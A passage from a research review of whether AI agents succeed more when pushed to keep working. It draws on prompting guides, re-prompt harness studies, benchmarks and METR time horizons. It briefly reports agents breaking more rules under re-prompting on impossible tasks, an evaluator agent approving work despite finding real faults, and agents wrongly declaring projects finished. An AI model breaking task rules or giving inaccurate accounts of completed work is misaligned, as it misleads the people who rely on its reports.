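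*SteadyThought* (2026) tries to correct the habit of leaving promising lines of thought by training models to prefer finishing them. Outcome rewards alone do little to discourage the habit, because a model can still earn the reward if it returns to the promising line before its budget runs out.

### What a clean test would hold fixed

A controlled test of the training incentive would train several copies of one model on the same tasks, in the same harness and with the same budget, changing only the training signal. One copy would receive no penalty for extra steps, another would be penalized for each attempt, and a third would learn by imitation. Every copy would have to be free to stop, and the researchers would count how often each did so on tasks it could solve and on impossible ones.

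Zhu and colleagues come closest to this. They compared several training methods using the same starting model, tasks and prompts, but did not include a count of voluntary stops. Their largest model has 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to commercial agents.

The number of turns an agent takes is not an adequate measure of learned persistence. In one training campaign described in *T1* (2026), a terminal agent's average run grew from 22 turns to 30 while 98.3% of its attempts to summarize its full history were failing. The agent had lost its record of what it had done and was repeating finished work.

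## Do agents get better results when they are made to keep going?

Agents often get better results when they are made to keep going, but some models gain nothing, and most published gains come from changing several things at once. A developer can push an agent by telling it at the start to keep going, or by having the harness send it back to work when it tries to stop.

### Instructions to keep going

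The most quoted figure for such an instruction comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, written in 2025 for a chat model. The guide recommends three reminders for every agent prompt. The first tells the model to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved". The second tells it to read files with its tools instead of guessing their contents. The third, which is optional, tells it to plan before each tool call and reflect on the result. OpenAI reports that the three together raised GPT-4.1's internal score on SWE-bench Verified by "close to 20%".

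OpenAI's guide doesn't show how much of this gain came from the persistence reminder. It gives a separate figure only for planning, which raised the pass rate by 4%. The rest may be due to the persistence reminder, the tool reminder or the combination. It is also unclear whether "20%" means percentage points or a relative increase. GPT-4.1 solved 55% of the problems in OpenAI's harness. If that was the score with the reminders, the score without them was about 35% in the first case and about 46% in the second. OpenAI doesn't report how often the model stopped early with and without the reminders.

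The persistence reminder also informs the model that it is an agent and that its turn will span many messages, whereas a chat model has learned to hand the turn back after each reply. OpenAI describes the effect as a change from a "chatbot-like state" to a more "eager" agent. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting a wrong assumption, and the reminder may not make the model more persistent if the prompt already makes clear that it is in an agent run.

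The longer prompt behind OpenAI's best score also tells the model that it has everything it needs and that the problem can definitely be solved without the internet. It instructs the model to make any tool call it announces. This addresses a mistake UK AISI described, which can end a run by accident.

OpenAI's later advice is more mixed. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI still suggested emphasizing persistence and completeness. For coding agents that use GPT-5.5, it recommends stating the acceptance criteria and when the agent should continue or ask for help, which is closer to a stopping rule than to an instruction to keep going.

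### Sending the agent back to work

Some re-prompt loops send the model back to work every time it tries to stop, and others first check whether the work is done.

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an unconditional loop designed to keep a coding assistant running for tens of hours. Whenever the model signaled that it was done, the harness sent the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." After a few hours, the agent still became less active and often fell into idling loops, so the researchers also reset its session every hour. Five minutes before each reset, the harness prompted the agent to update its memory files, which the next session could read.

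*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test of re-prompting. Three open models were given ten NP-hard problems, which have no known fast exact method. In one condition, the agents worked in an ordinary harness. In the other, the task instructions ended with a line telling the agent not to stop until it was fully done, and the harness re-prompted the agent up to six times when it tried to stop. The paper also quotes a similar instruction from the company Prime Intellect, whose harness for autonomous research tells its agent to "never stop, never ask for input".

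| | Ordinary harness | With the line and re-prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per run | 12.8 | 32.5 |
| Runs that submitted a valid solution | 60.0% | 78.9% |
| Average quality of the solution | 0.628 | 0.780 |

The re-prompts produced most of the gain. With the added line but before any re-prompt, the average quality was 0.650, so the line accounts for about 0.02 of the gain and the re-prompts for 0.13. The gain had leveled off by the fourth re-prompt. Lee and colleagues conclude that the agents got better at verifying their solutions but no better at searching for them. This fits the figures, since the share of valid solutions rose by about 32% and the average quality by only about 24%.

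This is the best evidence that pushing an agent can help, since each model served as its own comparison. It may even understate the effect, because the ordinary harness already told the agents to keep working until the task was complete. However, Lee and colleagues describe the re-prompt as a response to an agent that tries to stop with its goal unmet. If that rule applied here, each re-prompt also told the agent that its work wasn't finished, which an agent working alone would have had to find out for itself. The quality measure also counts the best valid solution so far, so extra work couldn't lower it. (The same re-prompts made agents break more rules when a task was impossible without doing so.)

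Other harnesses intervene more selectively. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a harness, found by automatic search, that holds back the agent's first usable submission and prompts the agent to check function names against the repository and the tests. When the step or time limit is near, the harness instead prompts the agent to submit its best effort, so that the run doesn't end without a submission.

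Preventing an early stop doesn't ensure that the agent finishes the task. In PushBench, a gate that kept agents working had little effect on most set-ups. *When May an Agent Stop?* reports a similar result for three kinds of fault held out of development. Requiring evidence before stopping cut premature stops from 6 of 18 runs to none, but properly supported completions rose only from 30 to 31 of 36.

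Sometimes the agent stops again. Liu and colleagues describe a run in the SkillHorizon benchmark in which GPT-5.6 Sol had to complete 81 pages of documentation. It submitted a final answer after finishing 11 pages and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool attempts. When the harness sent a neutral request for confirmation, the model submitted another final answer without using a tool. A more forceful message might have worked. But in *OptionWorld* (2026), a simulation of long-term personal assistants, agents sometimes restarted an action after a reminder but didn't finish the rest of the work in time.

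An agent that keeps going also has to work with the results of its earlier mistakes. *AgentRewind* (2026) compares an agent that continues from its current state after a failed check with one that can rewind to an earlier state. Rewinding beat the best alternative by a modest margin on tasks with short runs and by a much larger one on tasks with medium and long runs. An agent deep in a failed approach may benefit more from being able to rewind than from being told to keep going.

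### A second agent as the judge

Re-prompts work best when something can check whether the job is done, but many tasks have no simple test. In a 2026 engineering post on long-running apps, Anthropic describes using a separate agent to check the work. A planner turned a short request into a specification, a generator built the app, and an evaluator clicked through the running app as a user would. If the app fell below a threshold on any criterion, the generator received a list of faults and kept working on the app.

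In the post, an Anthropic engineer compared this harness with a single agent by asking both, running Claude Opus 4.5, for a program to make retro video games. The single agent produced a game in which the characters didn't respond to input. The harness produced one that worked, but cost more than 20 times as much. This is one comparison, and the harness changed the planning and the specification as well as the amount of work.

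With the newer Opus 4.6, the engineer removed much of the structure and asked for music production software. The run took about four hours and $124. The generator submitted an app that didn't let the user drag clips along the timeline, and the evaluator sent it back. In the next round, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. Greenblatt complained about skipped parts like these, and here the evaluator found them without human help.

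In early versions, the evaluator found real problems, then concluded that they weren't serious and approved the work, so the engineer had to revise the evaluator's instructions several times. On tasks that Opus 4.6 could already do reliably, the evaluator became an unnecessary expense.

More rounds didn't always give better results. In an earlier experiment with web design, the generator went through 5 to 15 rounds of criticism, and the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. A harness can also prompt an agent to change its approach. In this one, the generator had to decide after each round whether to refine its design or try something entirely different. For a museum's website, the generator spent nine rounds on a conventional page, then replaced it in the tenth with a three-dimensional gallery.

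### Wrapping up early as the context fills

Some models wrap up tasks too soon as they approach what they apparently take to be their context limit. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety" and found it to be strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Despite the name, Anthropic observed only the behavior, not a feeling.

The usual way to make room in an agent's context is compaction, in which the same agent continues from a summary. According to Anthropic's post, this wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5, so the engineers used context resets instead. The harness cleared the context completely and started a new agent, which read a handoff file describing the previous agent's work and the next steps. Resets use extra tokens and time, and the new agent has only the information in the file.

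A reset can also cause early quitting. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's earlier work, lists a failure in which an agent in a later session sees that much of the project exists and wrongly declares it finished. An explicit task list helps prevent this, and in Anthropic's earlier harness an initial agent wrote one before any coding began.

The problem shrank with the next model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Opus 4.5 no longer wrapped up early when engineers ran it in the harness they had built for Sonnet 4.5, and that the resets had become "dead weight". The other post says only that Opus 4.5 "largely" removed the problem. Greenblatt still saw Opus 4.5 stop near the end of its context, perhaps because his tasks were unusually difficult. Neither Anthropic nor Greenblatt published rates of early stopping.

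A nearly full context can't explain all early stopping. GPT-5.6 Sol's documentation run ended before any compaction. Liu and colleagues compared runs with and without compaction, giving equal weight to the same combinations of environment, task size and model. Runs with no compaction averaged 303 tool calls and completed 37.0% of their goals, while runs with at least one averaged 1,159 calls and completed 71.3%. An agent has to work for a long time before the harness needs to summarize anything, so this difference doesn't show that compaction helps. But it suggests that many of the agents that did least stopped well before their context became a problem.

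### AutoLab

*AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, June 2026), a benchmark paper, makes the strongest claim for persistence. It argues that an agent's persistence in measuring and improving its work is the dominant predictor of success on long tasks, and matters more than the quality of its first attempt.

AutoLab has 36 optimization tasks. Each starts with a working solution that could be much better, and the agent has 2 to 12 hours to improve it. Fifteen tasks involve speeding up ordinary software, such as a program that sorts 50 million numbers. Ten are puzzles, seven involve training or running AI models, and four involve code for graphics processors. The agent can test its work as often as it likes, but its final score comes from hidden inputs.

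The score depends on the starting version (the baseline) and on a solution written by a person (the reference). For tasks about speed, it is

score = ½ × log(baseline time / agent's time) / log(baseline time / reference time)

limited to values between 0 and 1. An agent that doesn't beat the baseline scores 0, and one that matches the reference scores 0.5. Most of the other tasks use a linear scale on which matching the reference scores 1. An average of 0.68 across all the tasks is therefore useful for comparing models but has no simple meaning of its own.

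Xu and colleagues tested 17 models, with three runs per task. Their main comparison covers 11 of them, and the table shows the seven whose stopping behavior they describe.

| Model | Average score | Average of the best runs | How its runs tended to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 0.76 | After many rounds (median 57 steps) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.50 | 0.59 | Early (median 12 steps) |
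| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.51 | Often at the time limit |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.36 | 0.53 | Often after little exploration |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.35 | 0.44 | Often after little exploration |
| Hunyuan 3 Preview | 0.31 | 0.45 | Often at the time limit |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.27 | 0.39 | Often at the time limit |

(A table in the appendix gives higher averages for the same models, such as 0.77 for Claude Opus 4.6, without explaining the difference.)

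The main example is a task called flash attention. The agent has two hours to speed up attention, a calculation at the core of language models, on a single processor thread. The baseline takes about 750 milliseconds and the reference takes 100. In its best run, Claude Opus 4.6 changed the code and measured the result 44 times, and got the time down to 18 milliseconds. Each round cut the time by about 8% on average. Under the formula, 18 milliseconds scores about 0.93, compared with 0.5 for the reference.

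Several other models stopped improving at 50 to 80 milliseconds. Qwen 3.6 Plus wrongly rejected one version as breaking the rules and submitted a worse one. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent most of its time on long reasoning between actions and ran out before it could follow up its best ideas. Grok 4.20 ran the evaluation script once and stopped.

Claude's run is a good example of productive persistence. It stood out because it kept finding improvements, though it took only about 40 minutes of the two hours. Grok's best run was the worst of the 11 models' best runs, but its average across all three runs on this task was 0.44, the fifth highest and above Gemini's 0.39. Stopping after a decent first attempt limited Grok's best result but made its results fairly dependable.

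### Is persistence the best predictor?

Xu and colleagues plot the models' average scores against their numbers of steps and running times, and report a clear positive correlation with both. But they give no coefficient for either, and they don't report the same comparison for the quality of first attempts, which the claim requires. The paper's only correlation coefficient, 0.84, is between how much a model's scores vary from run to run and the gap between its average and best scores.

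Even a strong correlation between steps and score wouldn't show that persistence causes success. Models may continue because they are still finding improvements and stop because they have run out of ideas. More capable models would then take more steps and score higher, even if making a weak model continue didn't improve its results. Claude Opus 4.6 is also an outlier in both steps and score, and with so few models, one outlier can produce much of a correlation.

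The other models fit the claim less well. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with about a fifth of Claude's steps. Hunyuan and Qwen often worked until their time ran out, yet scored lower than GPT-5.4 and Grok, which often stopped early. A long run also isn't always a sign of persistence. In 9 of its 12 runs on graphics processor tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro took fewer than ten actions before time ran out, because it spent the time reasoning.

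The failure labels can't settle whether agents do better when made to keep going, because they don't separate quitting from inability. Xu and colleagues read all 302 runs that scored zero, about a quarter of the runs by the 11 main models, and sorted them into four categories. One category, "capability gap", covers wrong answers, missing files and insufficient improvements, but also agents that gave up early without improving anything.

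A better test would keep the model and task the same and vary only how long the agent worked. The researchers could record each run's score after every round, or make agents continue after they had stopped.

### One model in three harnesses

AutoLab includes an experiment that comes closer to this. Xu and colleagues ran four models on 25 of the tasks in two further harnesses: pi-mono, which is lightweight, and mini-swe-agent, which was designed for fixing bugs. Models tended to submit too early in mini-swe-agent, so Xu and colleagues wrote a new prompt telling the agent not to submit its first working version and to keep optimizing until it reached the reference or had spent a meaningful part of its budget.

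| Model | pi-mono | Default harness | mini-swe-agent with the new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.21–0.27 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.21–0.27 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

(The figures for the default harness are averages calculated from the paper's other results, and the last column for MiMo and GPT-5.4 adds the reported changes to them.)

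Kimi K2.6 scored three times as high in mini-swe-agent as in pi-mono, while its cost per run rose from $0.40 to $2.05. Most of the score difference reflects how badly it did in pi-mono. Its score in mini-swe-agent was about 0.13 higher than in the default harness. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained the same amount over the default harness, and MiMo-V2.5 gained 0.20.

GPT-5.4 lost 0.03, which could be chance, since its usual variation between runs implies a standard error of about 0.025 for the difference. More surprisingly, it did best in pi-mono, where the other three models did worst. Xu and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's low rank mainly to early stopping, but its score didn't improve in the harness that discouraged early stopping. It improved in pi-mono, which has no such instruction. Unless GPT-5.4 ignored the instruction, something else about the default harness must have lowered its score.

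The experiment can't show how much of the gains came from persistence, because the prompt and the harness changed together. The new prompt also told agents to measure after every change and undo any that made the result worse, which could help even an agent that worked no longer than before. To separate the effects, Xu and colleagues would have had to run mini-swe-agent with its original prompt on the same tasks, or add the new prompt to the default harness.

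### Which models gain from a push?

Xu and colleagues suggest that models with weaker first attempts gain the most, because repeated testing lets them reach by trial and error what a stronger model produces in one pass. The results from their four models fit this explanation, as do those from Lee and colleagues' small open models, which gained mainly by turning invalid solutions into valid ones. But a model with a weak first attempt also needs feedback it can use and the ability to think of a better version. An agent without either will use the extra steps to produce duplicates, as many did in PushBench.

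The results also depend on the task. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) used an automatic method to write extra rules for an agent's harness. The rules helped on tasks where agents kept making the same avoidable mistakes, such as stopping too soon. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, the method found no rule worth keeping.

Raising an agent's interaction limit also doesn't force it to work longer. The *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes a search agent whose limit rose from 10 to 30 interactions. Its average use rose from 6.6 to only 11.7, and its accuracy rose from 25.2% to 28.4%. With a better harness, it reached 28.6% using 8.6 interactions, so improving the harness helped accuracy as much as raising the limit did.

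These results suggest that persistence doesn't depend on the model alone. Kimi K2.6 behaves very differently at $0.40 per run than at $2.05, and Anthropic's resets were essential for one Claude model but useless for the next. Even large differences in success rate between harnesses may have little to do with when a model stops. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 50 finance tasks in two harnesses, and its success rate was 18% in their main one and 84% in Codex. The harnesses differed in their tools, provider route and handling of context. In the main harness, the model completed about 90% of the individual goals on this type of task, so most of its failures there were probably near misses rather than cases of giving up.

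## How much of the growth in task length comes from persistence?

Nobody has measured how much of the growth in task length comes from persistence. Newer models do better than older ones even when both work for the same time, so persistence can't account for all of the growth. But extra working time also raises scores, and the two effects can amplify each other, so the share due to persistence depends on how one divides their combined effect.

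### What the time horizon counts

The usual measure of task length is the 50% time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model should complete half the time. METR has professionals attempt its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each model several times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. Kwa and colleagues give the curve as

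p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, so the formula is the same as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). When t equals h, p is one half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 1. On tasks twice as long as its horizon, it should succeed a third of the time.

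The horizon doesn't measure how long an agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. A model that writes a correct program on its first try can therefore have a longer horizon than an older model while working for less time.

METR also leaves out tasks that are long only because they repeat. It would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, finding 100 items in PushBench isn't a long task either, although it takes more persistence than most tasks. METR's example of a multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. That takes memory and adaptation as well as persistence.

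The table gives some of the horizons. METR published the first five in January 2026. The last comes from Cotra, who works at METR, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 1106 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6–7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
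| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

In January, METR estimated that models' time horizons had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, but every 88.6 days since 2024. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a later correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the January horizon estimates for those models are probably somewhat too high.

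METR's measurements are unreliable at the top of the scale. In January, it had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it had measured how long humans took for just five of them. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's newest evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Persistence probably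 helps less on tasks that need judgment, because an agent that can't tell a good design from a bad one gains little from making another.

Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equal improvements either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of that 2-to-30-minute range, so a modest change in behavior, such as less looping, could have produced a large part of the early growth.

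### METR's explanation

Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, combined with better logical reasoning and tool use. They don't list persistence itself, although an agent can adapt to a mistake only if it keeps working after making one.

This list is based on a reading of logs. Kwa and colleagues picked tasks on which newer models did much better than older ones. These involved training AI models, reverse-engineering compiled programs, solving security puzzles, recognizing the agent's own limits, and defeating an opponent's strategy. Contractors then read every run by every model on those tasks and noted possible reasons for the improvement. The counts showing less repetition in o1 than in GPT-4 came from a separate sample of failed runs.

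Reading logs is a good way to find out what changed, but it can't show how much each change contributed. The analysis used the tasks with the largest improvements, so the reasons may not apply to the rest. It also dates from a time when the longest horizon was about an hour, so it doesn't cover the roughly twelvefold growth between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argues that agents struggle more with "stringing together longer sequences of actions" than with a lack of skills or knowledge for single steps. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a post by someone who has worked at METR, also calls missing expertise an unlikely explanation for METR's results, because models seem to know the relevant fields well. Knowledge may still matter more than METR suggests, since several of the chosen groups of tasks need specialist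 expertise.

The post's other hypotheses are that long tasks require more judgment, give random errors more chances to occur, take models further from the situations they trained on, and require better time management. Early quitting isn't among them. The closest is time management, but one of the examples given for it is an agent that commits further to a failing approach, which is over-persistence.

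### Fewer errors per step

Random errors get the most attention of these explanations, partly because the mathematics is simple. Suppose that a task takes n steps, that each step fails independently with probability ε, and that any failure ruins the task. The chance of success is then

(1 − ε)^n

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of completing a task falls to one half after about 69 steps. With 0.5%, it takes 138 steps, and with 0.1%, 693. Raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.5% would be hard to notice on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task that an agent can complete half the time.

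The horizon grew about 89-fold between GPT-4 1106 and Claude Opus 4.5. If the number of steps rises in proportion to human time, a fall in the error rate per step from 10% to about 0.12% would be enough to explain this growth without any increase in persistence.

Toby Ord, a philosopher, suggested in 2025 that a constant hazard might explain METR's results. In this model, every minute of human time that a task takes adds the same risk of failure. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. In general,

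p = 0.5^(t/h)

Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h × log 0.8 / log 0.5, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should be 19 minutes, but METR found about 15. Across models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly one fifth as long as the 50% horizons, so the predicted ratio of 0.32 is too high.

The constant-hazard curve and METR's fitted curve give very different predictions for long tasks, even though an error of four minutes looks minor. The table compares these predictions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using a β of 1.

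| Human time for the task | Constant hazard | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 80% |
| 59 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 24% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 11% |

These figures are predictions from formulas, not measurements, and METR's curve is uncertain at that length. But data from real tasks show a similar result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its own research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so the rates for tasks of four to eight hours should have been about 5% and 21%. OpenAI's estimates were higher, at 13% and 35%.

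*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* makes the same objection from METR's data, where the fitted hazard, or rate of failure, falls as a task goes on. Agents might become more reliable once they have settled into a task, but the pattern would also appear if some tasks were much harder for a model than others of the same length. Suppose a model completes 90% of one kind of one-hour task and 10% of another, with equal numbers of each, so that it succeeds half the time overall. If both kinds double in length and each has its own constant hazard, the success rates fall to 81% and 1%, or 41% overall, compared with the 25% that a single constant hazard would predict.

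METR's results for GPT-5 show this kind of mixture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR now runs each task six times. If each run were a coin toss, the agent would succeed all six times on fewer than 2% of the tasks.

Many of GPT-5's failures therefore weren't random slips. Repeated fresh attempts could solve the third of tasks with mixed results, but not the third on which every run failed, unless those tasks had a small chance of success that a few runs didn't reveal. Otherwise, to solve them, the agent would have needed either more ability or a way to learn from its failed attempts.

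The kind of work matters as well as its length. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks that take a person from under five minutes to more than two hours. Scores, which gave partial credit for completed subtasks, fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. The same risk of failure for every minute of human work can't explain both results. They also expect errors to cluster, because a confused agent tends to stay confused.

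### Recovery changes the error rate

The simple formula assumes that any error makes the task fail, but agents can repair many of their errors. If an agent repairs half of its errors, an error rate of 1% has the same effect as a rate of 0.5% without repairs. Better recovery and better accuracy both lower the rate of unrepaired errors, so their effects on a time horizon are hard to tell apart.

Persistence matters here because an agent can repair an error only if it continues after the error and finds a fix that works. The table shows how these two conditions combine for an agent that makes an error on 1% of its steps.

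| Continues after an error | Repair works if it continues | Errors left unrepaired | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 92 |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 138 |
| 50% | 90% | 55% | 126 |
| 100% | 90% | 10% | 693 |

Always continuing makes the achievable task 1.5 times as long for an agent that is poor at repairs and 5.5 times as long for one that is good at them. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the same habit could help an early chat model only a little and a later one a lot.

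Persistence may help more on METR's tasks than in ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Few of METR's tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes, so an agent can usually try again. Persistence would help less in work where a wrong action deletes a customer's data.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that agents can complete. OpenAI's October figures suggest a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on its own research tasks, well below METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The two estimates involve different models, tasks and ways of judging human time, but the gap is a reason not to assume that an explanation of METR's trend also explains progress on real work.

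### Dividing the credit

Even complete data would not yield a single correct figure for persistence's share of the growth. For example, an agent's chance of success per attempt might rise from 0.1 to 0.5 while the number of attempts it makes rises from one to five. If the attempts are independent, the retry formula gives an overall success rate of 0.10 before the changes and 0.97 after them, a total gain of 0.87.

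| Order of the changes | Success after the first change | Gain from more attempts | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts, then better ones | 0.41 | 0.31 | 36% |
| Better attempts, then more of them | 0.50 | 0.47 | 54% |

Both calculations are correct. More attempts add 0.31 for the weaker agent and 0.47 for the stronger one, and the data don't determine which value to use. Averaging the two orders gives 45%, but averaging is a convention for splitting the credit, not a measurement of the agent.

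The ambiguity can be much larger when growth is measured in doublings of task length, as in METR's trend. In the repair example, the achievable length grows from 92 steps to 693. Switching to always continuing accounts for 20% of the doublings if it comes first and 85% if it comes second.

This also limits what a comparison like AutoLab's can establish. Persistence could separate successful agents from unsuccessful ones among current models, which can all make good use of extra steps, even if it would have helped the models of 2023 very little. A useful answer therefore has to include which model received extra time, how much it received, and what it did with that time.

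### Do newer models do better in the same time?

The best evidence comes from *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark that ByteDance's Seed research group published in July. Its 134 tasks include software projects, scientific data analysis, formal proofs and games, and recorded estimates of the human effort average 57 hours per task. Agents can test their work locally and submit it to a separate judge for feedback. Five models each made three 12-hour runs per task. These runs and further experiments totaled about 38,000 hours.

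The table shows the average of the best scores reached by each point, out of 100.

| Model | 2 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

GPT-5.5 scored slightly more in two hours than its predecessor GPT-5.4 did in six. Both ran in Codex with the same context setting, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. However, GPT-5.4's service was less available in the second half of the experiment, which may have lowered its later scores. A faster model can also do more work in the same two hours, writing more and running more tests.

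We can divide the credit in the same way using these real figures. GPT-5.4 scored 29.7 after two hours and GPT-5.5 scored 48.4 after twelve, a difference of 18.7 points. Ten more hours added 9.6 points to GPT-5.4's score and 11.6 to GPT-5.5's, so working time accounts for 51% or 62% of the difference, depending on which model's gain is used. These percentages depend heavily on the choice of two and twelve hours, since neither model gained even one point between ten and twelve hours.

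The time component also doesn't measure how willing the agents were to continue. The scores show how much the agents gained from additional hours, but the agents might not have used those hours if left alone. In one run that the ByteDance researchers describe in detail, the harness resumed the agent automatically.

The average scores follow a curve much like METR's, except that it rises with the agent's working time instead of falling with human time:

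S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here S_max is the score that the curve approaches, t_mid is the time when the agents reach half of it, and β again controls the steepness. The curve fits the 12-hour results almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.997 for every model. It also fits runs of up to 72 hours, though these cover only 18 tasks and two models. The close fit is less impressive than it sounds because a best score can never fall and averaging over many tasks smooths out the jumps. Other S-shaped curves fit nearly as well for the same reasons.

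Working longer brings diminishing returns. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points between the second and fourth hours but only 0.4 between the tenth and twelfth. If newer models do much better, working slightly longer is unlikely to be the main reason, unless earlier models stopped very early.

A second experiment in *EdgeBench* addresses differences in what the models already knew. The researchers chose 18 tasks on which models had similar scores on their first attempt, and measured how much each model improved over two hours. The gain was about eight times as large for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, as for GPT-5-Codex, from September 2025. Across the leading models, the gain doubled roughly every three months.

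The eightfold increase is hard to attribute to longer work because every model had the same two hours. More submissions don't explain the general trend either. Newer GPT models submitted more often, but newer models from other companies didn't, and later models turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements. That looks more like better adaptation than greater persistence. Still, similar first attempts don't prove equal knowledge, because a model may have knowledge that becomes useful only after the first hour. The 18 tasks are also a selected set.

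*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tests GPT-6 Astra without chain of thought, so the model can't write out its reasoning before it answers. Astra reached at least 98% accuracy on 10 of 37 benchmarks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5. Persistence can't account for this improvement because the model answers immediately. These tasks are far simpler than METR's long ones, though, so the result shows that the ability to answer without written reasoning is growing, but not how much it contributes to work that takes hours.

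### What an agent gains by continuing

Working continuously can produce better results than spending the same time on fresh attempts. *EdgeBench* gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks. Its average score was 43.0 when it worked continuously, and 36.1 when the time was split into six separate two-hour attempts and the best result was kept. The continuous runs could build on earlier feedback, while each fresh attempt started with nothing. Part of the difference may arise simply because the separate attempts had to repeat the same preparation.

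The retry formula leaves out this benefit of experience. A continuous run can also carry a mistaken idea forward, but on these tasks Opus 4.8 evidently gained more from experience than it lost this way.

The benefits of persistence can be uneven, as in one of the 12-hour runs, where GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves from the original detector data. Only 27 of its 224 submissions improved the best score by at least 0.1 percentage points. The score rose from 42.8 for the first valid version to 67.0 after the last improvement. The biggest jump came between the fourth and fifth hours, after feedback had shown that the agent's model of the source was the main weakness. An agent would have missed this jump if it had quit after a long series of failed submissions or kept refining the wrong part.

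How much an agent achieves in a given time also depends on how well it retains what it has learned. On 42 of the tasks, after two hours of work, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher with a context of a million tokens than with one of 200,000. After twelve hours, it scored 4.4 points higher. Comparing only how long the agents worked would not show this effect.

### The missing experiment

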